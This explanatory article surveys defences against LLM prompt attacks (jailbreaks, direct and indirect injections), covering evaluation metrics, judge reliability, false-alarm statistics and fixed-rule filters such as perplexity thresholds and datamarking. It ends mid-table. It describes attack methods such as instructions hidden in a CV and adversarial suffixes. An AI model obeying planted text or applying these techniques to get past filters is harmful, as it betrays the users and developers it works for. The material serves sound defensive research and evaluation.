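# Defences against prompt attacks: fixed rules, adversarial training and learned detectors, and how far they scale

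## What prompt attacks are and how defences differ

A prompt attack is text written to make a large language model (LLM) do something its developer or user does not want. An LLM generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers build LLMs into chatbots, search engines and coding tools, and increasingly into agents, in which the model reads email, browses the web or runs commands on a person's behalf. A jailbreak is a prompt attack in which the user tries to obtain content the developer forbids. A prompt injection is a prompt attack that overrides the instructions governing a system. An indirect prompt injection is placed in material the system reads, such as an email or a web page.

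Defenders can write fixed rules about text or actions, train the model itself on attacks, or train a separate detector that labels text as safe or unsafe. Any of these can do well against a short list of known attacks. A defence scales if it keeps working and stays practical to run as attacks become more numerous and varied, attackers put in more effort, and ordinary traffic grows.

### One stream of text

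A chat window shows separate speakers, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used programming library, describes how a conversation is converted into this form. The program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. A template then joins the messages into one string and inserts special markers where messages start or end. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model can use quite different markers, so a marker gets its meaning only from training.

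Tool results go into the same string. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the gpt-oss format uses the example of a question about the weather in San Francisco. The developer message describes a weather tool, and the user message asks the question. The model writes a call to the tool, ordinary software runs it, and the result (sunny) is added to the string under a header with the tool's name. The model then continues the whole string, including the system message, to produce its answer. When instructions conflict, the guide gives priority to the system message, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. The model has to learn this ranking in training, because nothing in the format enforces it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) observes that models resolve conflicting instructions through learned heuristics, not hard constraints.

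Older software had a similar fault called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a careless program pastes it into a query that the database then executes. Programmers can prevent this by fixing the structure of the query first and then inserting the user's input as a value that can never become a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this remedy does not carry over to language models. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection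 has.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether training builds the missing boundary inside models anyway. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five roles and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers in place, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the entire conversation marked as user text. The style of the text had determined the result, and the markers had almost no effect. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time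 where the classifier registered the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it registered the most. That is a correlation, but separate experiments in which the researchers changed only the style of a text point to style as a cause.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tests eight models on harmless conflicts between a system instruction and a user instruction, mostly about formatting and wording. Some models tended to follow the system, others tended to follow the user, and for the rest it made no difference which of the two gave the instruction. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, usually followed the user, yet its internal states showed which instruction would win, and adjusting those states raised compliance with the system from 13% to 53%. So a model may hold usable information about the conflict that its output does not reflect. The adjustment was tested on only four conflicts,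 none of them an attack. A more radical proposal, *ASIDE* (2025), changes the architecture so that from its first layer onward the model represents which tokens are instructions and which are data.

### Jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect injections

In a jailbreak, a user presses a general chatbot for something its developer has trained it to decline, such as a cruel poem about a classmate. In a direct injection, the user's text conflicts with the developer's instructions, which should prevail. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that must help without giving answers away, and a student who asks it to please just solve the equation. The solution, x = −1, is not itself forbidden, and a polite plea is about the mildest form an injection can take, perhaps too mild to call an "attack". David C gives an example of an indirect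 injection, in which a recruiter uses a model to score CVs and a candidate, without ever touching the recruiter's system, hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes the poem from the equation by the objective in the user's prompt. In a jailbreak, such as the poem, the model's safety rules forbid that objective. In a direct injection, such as the equation, the rules allow it, but it conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. A model could therefore resist every jailbreak and still give the student the answer. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) adds a distinction based on who gives the command. The poem and the equation both come from a genuine user, but the line in the CV comes from somebody with no authority over the recruiter's assistant.

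Sources define jailbreaks and prompt injections differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes the jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack". *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) follows NIST, but notes that NIST uses "direct prompt injection" as a synonym for "direct prompting attack" on some pages and as a narrower category on another. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, so the two categories overlap but neither contains the other. For example, a user can jailbreak a model that has no system prompt, and so no instruction to override, while an injection that makes a support bot recommend a competitor breaks only the application's own rules. The *PIAtlas* definitions seem the most useful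 for judging defences, because they separate stopping jailbreaks from stopping injections, and a defence might be good at only one. They also allow for attacks that are both, such as planted text that hijacks an agent and then leads it to produce forbidden content.

### When refusing is enough

Refusing is enough to defend against a jailbreak, because the person making the request is the attacker. A model that declines to write a cruel poem, for example, withholds nothing that anyone was entitled to.

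With an indirect injection, the user is the victim. If the recruiter's assistant stops work whenever it meets a planted instruction, the recruiter gets no assessment, and anyone can stall the hiring round by planting one. NIST lists this kind of disruption among attackers' goals. The assistant has to ignore the hidden line and score the CV on its merits. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) sets two aims, that the model ignore the injection and that it answer the user well whether or not an injection is present. In a calendar example from OpenAI, a tool's output contained a planted instruction. GPT-5 Mini produced the words the attacker wanted, while a version with extra training returned the user's next appointment. Flat refusal would be wrong for the maths tutor too. In OpenAI's example, the tutor correctly withholds the answer and starts factoring the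 equation with the student.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, classified 41 papers on defences and found eight defences that reject the whole job when they detect an injection, and only six that can act on a single segment of text or less.

An agent cannot ignore every instruction in outside material. A coding agent has to follow a project's configuration file, and an assistant may be told to choose between two actions depending on a document's contents. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and argue that most benchmarks leave them out, which makes defences that cut the agent off from what it reads look better than they are. When they tested eight defences on a benchmark that included such tasks, none combined trustworthy protection with full usefulness and low delay.

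### What the attacker can see and change

Researchers grade attackers by what they can observe. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, like a customer typing into a support chat. A grey-box attacker also gets scores, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which some programming interfaces return. A white-box attacker has the full weights and can calculate how each change to a text shifts the model's response. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 28 assumed black-box access. Keeping weights secret gives only limited protection, because some attacks found on open models also work on closed ones, as NIST notes.

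Where an attacker can place text does not determine what the attacker can see. The job candidate controls the CV but may never see any of the assistant's output. The student with the maths tutor sees every reply and can try again immediately, but cannot write into anyone else's documents.

It also matters whether the attacker knows the defence. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks written before anyone examined the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises each attempt according to how the system responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) is named for this advantage, since the defender has to commit first. Ye and colleagues cite cases in which models with near-perfect benchmark scores failed almost every time against adaptive attacks and human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

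### Where defences act

Each family of defence would protect the recruiter's assistant differently. A fixed rule on text might delete invisible characters from each CV, block certain phrases, or put markers around the CV to show that it is outside material. A fixed rule on actions leaves the text unchanged but limits what the program can do, for instance by requiring a human to click before it sends an invitation. Adversarial training changes the model's weights before the recruiter uses it, by training it on attacks paired with the desired responses. A detector is a separate trained component that reads each CV or output and flags suspected attacks.

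Published surveys classify defences differently. Wang and colleagues sort their 41 papers into 18 that act on text, seven that act on the model and 16 that act on execution. But 11 of the 18 are detection filters, which are more like a virus scanner than a marker around a CV. Barcha Correia and colleagues reviewed 88 studies and group defences mainly by the stage at which a developer applies them, from training to deployment. Hong and colleagues give each method every label that fits.

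The families of defences overlap. DefensiveTokens are added to the input, like a written reminder, but training sets their numerical values. Some detectors read the main model's internal states, so they need the same access to the model as retraining does. Markers around outside text work better when the developer has trained the model to respect them. In several systems that restrict actions, another LLM writes the restrictions for each task, so ordinary code may strictly enforce a rule based on a model's fallible interpretation of what the user wanted.

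Where a defence acts also determines who can use it and what it can miss. An external filter can protect a model that a company rents over the internet and cannot retrain, but it may overlook a disguised request. Hong and colleagues also point out that checking the output cannot undo a tool action that software has already carried out. David C argues that marking, training and detection all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so he would put more weight on ordinary code that limits the system's actions. This is a strong argument for requiring a human click in the recruiter example, but it helps much less in the example of the chatbot and the poem, where the harmful act is the text itself.

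### Four meanings of scale

One sense of scalability concerns the variety of attacks. The attack distribution is the whole range of attacks a defence will meet, with how often each kind occurs, and no test list covers all of it. Rewording an attack is easy, and David C warns against blocking known phrases because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase them. But all those rewordings may share one attack strategy, the underlying way the attack works, and new strategies pose a different challenge from new wordings. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) sorts injections along nine dimensions, including whether the source is trusted, whether the attacker has split the text into pieces, and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Success at detecting complete commands in web pages doesn't show that a detector can catch fragments spread over three emails. Training data can have similar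 gaps. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that training models on a further type of conflict, in which the system message and the user message each set a text-processing task for the other, improved how well they followed the hierarchy beyond what existing conflict types had achieved.

A single attacker can also make many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt succeeds with probability 1% and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers can do better than repeat themselves, since automated search methods use each response to improve the next attempt, though these methods require more queries and often a helper model. NIST cautions that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can do.

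A high volume of ordinary traffic also strains a defence, even when nobody attacks. A mail filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages is a nuisance to one person, but at a million harmless messages a day it produces 10,000 false alarms. Computing costs also grow with traffic. Some defences run several altered copies of every prompt through the model, and Wang and colleagues found that execution-level defences could cost up to three times as much as an unprotected agent.

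Finally, someone has to keep the defence up to date. NIST recommends continuing to evaluate models after release because new attacks appear and models change. If a firm replaces the model behind its email assistant, the new model does not inherit the resistance the old one acquired in training, and a detector that read the old model's internal states needs retraining. The firm's rules about which tools the assistant may use can stay the same until someone gives it a new tool.

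## Measuring whether a defence works

A recruiter could test a defence for a CV assistant by running the assistant on 100 ordinary CVs and 100 CVs that contain a planted instruction, first without the defence and then with it. The table gives the five most important measures, with invented results.

| Measure | Formula | The recruiter's result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | attacked cases in which the attacker succeeds ÷ all attacked cases | 10 of 100, or 10% |
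| Defence gain | attack success rate without the defence − attack success rate with it | 40% − 10% = 30 points |
| Benign utility | tasks the system completes with no attack present ÷ all such tasks | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Utility under attack | attacked cases in which the system completes the user's task ÷ all attacked cases | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| False-positive rate | harmless inputs the defence blocks or flags ÷ all harmless inputs | 5 of 100, or 5% |

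The two utility measures come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. An attacked task counts as completed only if the agent also avoids harmful side effects. By that rule, the attack succeeded in 10 of the recruiter's cases and the assistant completed its task in 60. In the other 30, the assistant neither obeyed the attacker nor assessed the candidate, but these cases still count as successes for the defence when measured by attack success rate.

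### Models that cannot follow the attack

Hong and colleagues tested 11 models with 20 jailbreak attacks and nine defences. They queried six models through online interfaces (the hosted models) and ran the other five themselves, with access to the weights (the local models). Four attacks and four defences needed access to a model's internals, so they ran only on the local models. Counting "no attack" and "no defence" as settings, that gives 6 × 17 × 6 + 5 × 21 × 10 = 1,662 combinations. Each combination ran on the same 100 harmful prompts, and three automated judges scored the outputs. Half of the prompts were ones that models often answered without any attack, and half were ones they seldom answered. This mix leaves room for both attacks and defences to show an effect, but the resulting rates are a poor estimate for harmful requests in general.

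Because the prompts stayed the same, the researchers could compare the answers to each one with and without an attack. Without defences, the 16 attacks that worked on both groups turned a safe answer into a harmful one 20.4% of the time on the hosted models and 21.2% on the local ones. But attacks also turned harmful answers into safe ones, 4.2% of the time on the hosted models and 20.3% on the local ones. The most extreme case was Ministral-8B, a small local model, which gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain prompts but to 24.8% on average once an attack had rewritten them.

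Many of the attacks disguise a request, which the model has to decode before it can answer. In examples that Hong and colleagues checked, Ministral-8B returned nothing because it failed to decode the request, not because it had become more cautious. Someone who saw only the 24.8% could mistake this failure for safety, and might be surprised when a more capable replacement decoded the request and answered it.

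Agents can get good scores for similar reasons. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), an undefended agent built on Llama 3.1 8B carried out the attacker's task only 4.24% of the time, but it completed only 24.85% of the user's tasks under attack. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt. The researchers found from the logs that the agent often put off financial actions because the instructions were vague. They then told it to act without asking for clarification, to make the test more informative.

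Sometimes a test is broken and the attack never reaches the agent, which could make the defence look perfect. To prevent this, the test program in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) stops a run if it cannot find the place where the planted text should go.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The crudest way to judge whether a jailbreak worked is to search the response for phrases such as "I cannot" and count the attack as successful if none appear. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. For attacks that translate a request into a less widely used language, the phrase search gave a success rate of 96.0% and the scoring model gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 responses from one target model and found that 31 had only translated the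 request back into English.

A language model can also be an unreliable judge. Hong and colleagues tested the HarmBench judge, a classifier that takes a response and a description of the forbidden behaviour, on nearly 400 saved outputs from one attack on Qwen3-8B. The attack had four versions, each using a different helper model to write it. The judge marked 83–94% of the outputs harmful, depending on the version, when the description was the full attack prompt, but only 3–18% of the same outputs when it was the original plain request.

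A judge can make errors whether it is given the attack prompt or the plain request. The attack prompt may sound harmful and influence the verdict on a harmless answer, while the plain request may no longer match the answer because the attack changed the task. Hong and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a third judge that was given only the output and marked 27–61% harmful. They had not yet compared any of the judges with human labels, so it is unclear which judge's range is closest to the truth.

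*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges against more than 6,000 human labels and found that the judges performed little better than chance. This is partly because the researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The result therefore applies to doubtful cases, and a judge could do much better on a full set of responses. Doubtful cases still matter, because an attack that generates thousands of responses has many chances to produce one that the judge misclassifies. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false verdicts.

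Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of judging errors. Let *a* be the true attack success rate, *h* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is then

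*ha* + *f*(1 − *a*).

Suppose that attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two models, and that the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks (*h*) and 16% of failed ones (*f*) as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable.

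A high attack success rate is also a poor measure of safety when the test prompts aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it.

For agents, a program can often check whether the attacker's action took place, and Wang and colleagues found that four of five injection benchmarks relied mainly on such exact checks. These checks can miss cases where the agent attempts the action but fails. *Render Before Reading* reports a strict rate, which requires the attacker's goal to be completed with the right details, and a relaxed rate, which also counts failed attempts at the harmful action. The relaxed rate seems the better guide to whether the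 agent was fooled, because an agent that tries to send money to an attacker but gets the account number wrong has not resisted the attack.

Papers also differ in what they count. Most jailbreak papers report the share of requests for which an attack succeeded, not the share of individual attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. An attack's settings also affect its success rate. Hong and colleagues raised one attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B from 27% to 61% by changing only the model that helped to write the attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best single setting of an attack missed many prompts that other settings could break, a gap of 18 to 33 percentage points.

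### Gains and costs

Defence gain is the attacks a defence stops minus the safe responses it turns harmful, as a share of all prompts. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 prompts without a defence and on 30 with it, a gain of 10 points. The defence may have stopped 10 attacks and changed nothing else, or it may have stopped 25 and turned 15 safe responses into harmful ones. Hong and colleagues call it backfire when a defence turns a safe response harmful, and they measured it in 17.7% of cases for one defence.

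The gain also depends on how often attacks succeed without the defence. Across the 16 attacks, the average success rate without a defence was 4.7% against GPT-5.2 and 49.2% against DeepSeek-V3, so no defence could have an average gain above 4.7 points on GPT-5.2. A paper that tests its defence only on weak models can therefore report a larger gain than one that tests a better defence on a stronger model.

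A defence can lower the attack success rate by making the system less useful. *CT0* (2026) tested several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks, each with two fixed attacks, giving 64 attacked runs. Two guards built on trained models let through 4 and 2 of the 64 attacks. But with the first guard, the agent completed only 13 of the 32 ordinary tasks, compared with 22 with the second and 23 with no guard. A third guard, based on fixed text patterns, stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed its task in only 18 of the attacked runs, down from 42 with no guard.

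Benign utility can be misleading when the tasks are too narrow. One defence in Hong and colleagues' experiment raised the local models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.4 points but lowered their scores on two instruction-following tests by 13 and 13.9 points. High benign utility is also not evidence of security, since a system with no defence may have it.

Utility under attack is hard to score accurately. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that one task in an existing benchmark required the user's inbox to contain exactly one new message at the end, so an agent failed if it sent the right message and a harmless extra one. In other tasks, the planted text had replaced information that the agent needed, so the agent could fail without following the attacker's instructions. Correcting such faults raised measured utility under attack by more than 18%, with no improvement in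 any defence.

### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and 0.1% of them are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. Each day it flags 990 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so only about 9% of its 10,980 flags are correct.

Staff who review every flag read about 11 prompts for each attack they find, and a detector that blocks prompts automatically rejects about ten harmless prompts for each attack it stops. Catching the last ten attacks would barely change this, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would make about half of the flags correct. *PromptShield* (2025) therefore argues that detectors should aim first for a very low false-positive rate.

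In general, if *r* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* now the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right (called precision) is

*rd* ÷ [*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*].

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses the measured error rates of real detectors to calculate what share of their flags would be correct. For the best detector, the share is 89.3% if one input in ten is an attack, 43.1% if one in 100 is, and 7.0% if one in 1,000 is. Results from a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts give little indication of this drop.

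The false-positive rate depends on which harmless texts the researchers chose. The same detector flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in the ordinary test set but 31.4% of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, which Shire and Kim drew from public sources. Its F1 score, a common measure combining precision with the share of attacks caught, was 0.988 on the ordinary set. The security-related prompts were deliberately difficult, so 31.4% does not predict the rate most services would see, though it could be a serious warning for a company whose customers constantly ask about computer security.

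The false-alarm rate also depends on what the detector counts as one input. Some detectors divide a long document into overlapping windows and flag the whole document if any window looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates the effect for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. If each window independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the document has a 98% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰²).

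Most detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, so detection rates can be compared only at the same false-positive rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers set the threshold using the same harmless texts they used to test the detectors. They acknowledge that this makes the results look better than they would in a real service, which has to choose its threshold in advance.

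### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a defence stops all of 100 independent attacks in a test. If each attack has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so the test cannot rule out a success rate near 3% with the usual 95% confidence. For the service above, which faces 1,000 attacks a day, a 3% rate would mean about 30 successful attacks a day.

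Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the exact formula to calculate that ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful prompts, can bring the limit down to 0.57% at best. For the pattern-based guard in *CT0*, which stopped 64 of 64 attacks, the limit is about 4.6%.

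When no attacks succeed, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though the true success rate may be above zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using that formula for small tests and describes two alternatives that work better, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

Attempts are often not independent either. Ten rewordings of one request tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than ten unrelated requests. Kaur gives a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 prompts in ten families of ten provide about as much information as 53 independent prompts. The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack in the test, however large the sample.

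Comparing two defences takes still more data. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%. With only 100 prompts per defence, a ranking based on rates of 1% and 0% depends on a single successful attack.

### Reading a results table

The pattern-based guard in *CT0* and a detector in *AutoDojo* (2026) both reached an attack success rate of 0%, but these results give no reason to prefer either defence. *CT0* tested its guard against two fixed attacks on 32 tasks. With the guard, the agent failed more than half of the attacked tasks it would otherwise have completed. *AutoDojo* used a static test on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which resisted more than 90% of the attacks without the detector. The detector cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%.

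Before comparing results from different papers, a reader should look for these details in both:

- The attack success rate for the same model without the defence. For jailbreaks, the table should also show how often the model answers the plain requests.
- The rule for success, including what the judge saw and how often it agreed with people on outputs from that model and that attack.
- The attacks and their settings, the number of attempts at each request, and whether the attacker could adapt to the defence.
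- Benign utility and, for agents, utility under attack, with and without the defence.
- The false-positive rate, the kind of harmless text behind it, and whether it refers to a passage, a document or a whole task.
- The number of cases behind each percentage, with an interval that remains valid when the count is zero.

Papers and company reports often omit some of these details. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact total. When details are missing, it is safer to compare rows within a single table, where the researchers at least used the same prompts and judge, than to compare the table's best row with a number from another paper.

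## Filtering and marking text with fixed rules

### Word and pattern lists

The simplest fixed rule is a list of forbidden words or phrases. Ordinary code searches each prompt or response for them, then deletes the match or blocks the whole text. An entry can also be a pattern that covers several spellings, for instance by allowing any number of spaces inside a phrase.

Blocking a list of words works well only if attackers use words that other people seldom need. One filter that Hong and colleagues tested replaced "bomb" and "kill" with a redaction mark only when they were in lower case, so it would have missed "Kill" at the start of a sentence. A filter that matches letters rather than whole words would also find "kill" in the word "skills" on the CVs the recruiter receives.

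A developer can fix both faults in a minute. Other languages and encodings (ways of writing the same text in different symbols) are harder to cover. A list of ten words in 20 languages and five encodings has 1,000 entries, before adding synonyms. Code can shorten the list by first converting text to a standard form, but this only works for disguises the developer has thought of.

An indirect injection may contain no suspicious words. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars, which is harmless when it comes from the account holder but an attack when it appears in a document. A word list cannot distinguish the two requests because their wording is the same.

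### Perplexity thresholds

Keyword filters also struggle with adversarial suffixes, as the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) notes. These are strings of apparent nonsense that a search program produces and an attacker adds to a request. They contain no predictable words, but they do look odd, and perplexity measures how odd a text looks to a language model. For a text *x* of *t* tokens,

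PPL(*x*) = exp[−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)],

where *p* is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it, and the sum runs over all *t* tokens. Suppose the model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. The model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the last token had a probability of 1/8,000 instead, the perplexity would be 40. But in a 30-token text whose other tokens averaged 4, that same odd token would raise the total only to about 5.2.

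In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small and now very old model, to score 1,407 machine-generated suffix attacks and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, which was roughly the best single threshold they found. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often short, or contained code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or languages other than English. Even one extra letter can push a harmless sentence over the threshold. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" 1,045.

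They reduced the false alarms by training a small classifier on perplexity and length together, which made the filter a simple learned detector rather than a fixed rule. It caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like ordinary prose. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an automated injection attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text.

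A long harmless passage can hide a short odd one by lowering the prompt's average perplexity. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, therefore also scored prompts in windows of ten tokens. The windowed filter caught every suffix attack against five small models, but it also flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions on average. When the attack program also tried to keep perplexity low, about 20% of its attacks passed the windowed filter, but these attacks were hardly more effective than plain requests. The researchers attributed this to the weak search methods available in 2023 and warned that these might improve.

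The choice of scoring model also matters. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of detecting AI-written text, attributes GPT-2's poorer results on multilingual text to its mostly English training, which makes its probabilities less stable in other languages. A threshold set on English prompts could therefore block many more harmless prompts in other languages.

### Delimiters, marks and repeated tasks

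A developer can leave outside text in the prompt and tell the model where it came from, instead of blocking it. Usually, the developer puts delimiters, such as a pair of unusual symbols, around the text and adds an instruction not to obey anything between them. Another method is to repeat the user's task after the outside text, so that the last instruction the model reads is genuine. The recruiter's assistant would read the request to score a CV, then the CV, then the same request again.

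Both methods assume that the model will keep to the stated boundary or the repeated task whatever the outside text contains. One reason to doubt this is Ye and colleagues' finding that style mattered far more than markers. Repeating the task also seems a weak defence against an injection that adds a second task, since the model can do both.

Hines and colleagues tested delimiters on 1,000 documents, each containing a planted instruction to reply with a particular keyword. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo. A warning in the system prompt barely helped, while a warning plus delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Hines and colleagues still advise against delimiters, because an attacker who learns which symbols the developer uses can imitate them.

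They recommend marking the text throughout. In datamarking, code replaces every space with a special character, so that a line in a CV becomes "Led^a^team^of^five", and the system prompt explains the mark. This reduced the attack success rate on document summaries from about 50% to 3.1% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, with no loss on four standard language tests. On questions about documents, 8% of attacks still succeeded against that model and 1% against GPT-4. Encoding the whole document, for example in base64, reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates further, to 0% on summaries and 1.8% on questions. But GPT-3.5-Turbo often misread the encoded text and did much worse on ordinary tasks, whereas GPT-4 handled most of them.

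Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why marking works. One possible explanation is that datamarking changes how every word looks, while delimiters change only the start and end of the text. This would fit Ye and colleagues' result.

A developer can make marks hard to imitate by choosing them at random for each request. If a mark is five symbols drawn from a set of 20, an attacker has a one in 3.2 million (20⁵) chance of guessing it. This doesn't stop an attacker who can get the model to follow instructions in marked text, since that attack doesn't require guessing the mark.

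The test was also easy for the defence, because all the attacks were variations on a single simple instruction and an attack counted as successful only if the model abandoned its task completely. In the same paper, adding a few worked examples of ignored injections to the system prompt also cut attack success below 5%. The researchers were rightly suspicious of this result, because the examples resembled the attacks in the test.

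### Rewriting and perturbing the input

Some attacks depend on an exact string of characters, so changing the string may make them fail. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase each prompt before the protected model received it.

| Model | Attack, no paraphrase | Attack, paraphrased | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
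| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca, which answered nearly all harmful requests even without an attack, because paraphrasing only restores the resistance a model already had. It would probably work less well against a jailbreak that relies on a fictional scenario or an emotional appeal, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

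Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Occasionally the paraphraser answered the prompt instead of rewriting it, so the protected model received that answer as its input and thanked the user for the information.

A milder change is to split words into smaller tokens than usual, without changing the visible text. This cut the suffix attack's success rate against Vicuna from 79% to 52%. But Vicuna also answered plain harmful requests more often, 11% of the time instead of 6%, apparently because its safety training had covered only normally split text. Against Falcon-7B, the attack's success rate rose from 70% to 78%.

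SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and combines the results. *Against The Achilles' Heel* reports that it cut the success rate of GCG, a well-known suffix attack, to below 1%. The survey also describes erase-and-check, which removes tokens one at a time and runs a safety filter on each shortened prompt. If the attacker has added a suffix of at most 20 tokens, one of the shortened versions is the plain request, so the method is guaranteed to catch the attack as long as the filter recognises that request as harmful. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that reword the request, and the method needs 21 checks per prompt even if it removes tokens only from the end. The extra checks can also add false alarms, as with detectors that read a document in windows.

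### Nine defences against the same jailbreaks

Hong and colleagues compared several of these methods under the same conditions. The table shows average attack success without and with each defence, the percentage-point change in accuracy on 100 harmless multiple-choice questions, and the average time per run. They tested the hosted models against 16 attacks and the local models against 20.

| Defence | Hosted: attack success | Hosted: accuracy | Local: attack success | Local: accuracy | Seconds |
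|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output word filter | 26.5% → 2.7% | −60.6 | 37.9% → 2.5% | −34.0 | 9.1 |
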